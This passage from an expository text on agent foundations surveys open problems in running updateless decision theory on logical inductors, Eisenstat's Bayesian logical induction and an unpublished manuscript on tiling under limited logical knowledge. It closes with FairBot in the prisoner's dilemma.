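Because a logical inductor's early prices are unreliable, the agent should use what it has worked out since, except where there is a good reason not to. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor who flips a coin. On heads he asks the agent for $10, and on tails he pays the agent $100 if it would have paid on heads. Nobody knows the coin's bias, but the agent sees some practice flips first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If he averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, it should ignore the ones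 it saw and pay. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own computation in the same way, but they don't yet know how to define this.

The second obstacle is the size of belief states. An updateless agent has to consider every belief state it might be in, but a sentence that lists all of a logical inductor's prices on some day is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced by then.

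Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction, which was unpublished when *Understanding Trust* described it, addresses the size problem. It starts with a logical inductor whose prices are coherent every day and assigns new prices to the sentences too long for the original market. Let Q stand for a possible list of tomorrow's prices. The new prices must satisfy

*today's price of S = sum over all lists Q of (today's price of "tomorrow's list is Q") × (the price of S in Q)*

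If two lists are equally likely, with S at 60 cents in one and 90 cents in the other, today's price must be exactly 75 cents. Theorem 4.12.1 guarantees this only approximately and in the limit. Tomorrow's price change then works like ordinary learning from an observation, so UDT can be updateless about it.

However, the equation has a useless solution in which the agent is certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, so it assigns probability 0 to any change. Demski and colleagues conclude that the construction needs further conditions. Martín Soto proposed one that would extend belief in a general claim to its instances, even very long ones. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some set of such conditions would allow UDT 1.0 to run on a logical inductor. Demski and Soto had earlier produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling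 theorem.

### An attempt to do without full logical knowledge

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned, undated manuscript that cites work from September 2025, tries to weaken the assumptions of Theorem 3. It shows no sign of peer review, so its theorems are best read as claims.

Its first step is simple and looks sound. If the agent's expectation from its later choice falls short of the best pair's value by up to ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, then repeating the proof of Theorem 3 shows that the agent can prefer a self-modification by at most ε.

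The manuscript then argues that the average shortfall over all days so far approaches zero, using the agent of Oesterheld and colleagues, which tests hypotheses that promise rewards. Errors in the other steps are supposed to average out as well. The argument requires the agent to see its rewards, which it may never do in the button problem, and the manuscript adds conditions on how the agent's choices are related. In one version, learning one of its actions tells the agent nothing about the other, and one action is best whatever the other is. In another, the agent commits to trying every pair of actions infinitely often but less and less frequently, and each pair has a fixed average reward.

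An average that approaches zero is weak protection against self-modification, because a permanent rewrite needs only one day when the agent strongly prefers it. Suppose the agent has that preference on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By day 1,024 there have been 11 such days, about 1 percent of the total, and the share approaches zero as the days go on.

The manuscript leaves open what happens when the successor runs its own inductor, with prices that differ from its predecessor's. The first agent must then reason about another reasoner, much as separate agents do in games. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to the resulting uncertainty. It starts with FairBot, a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. A time-limited FairBot either finds the proof or doesn't, while a logical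 inductor can assign a probability in the meantime. For some pairings of such programs, researchers have only conjectures about the outcome.
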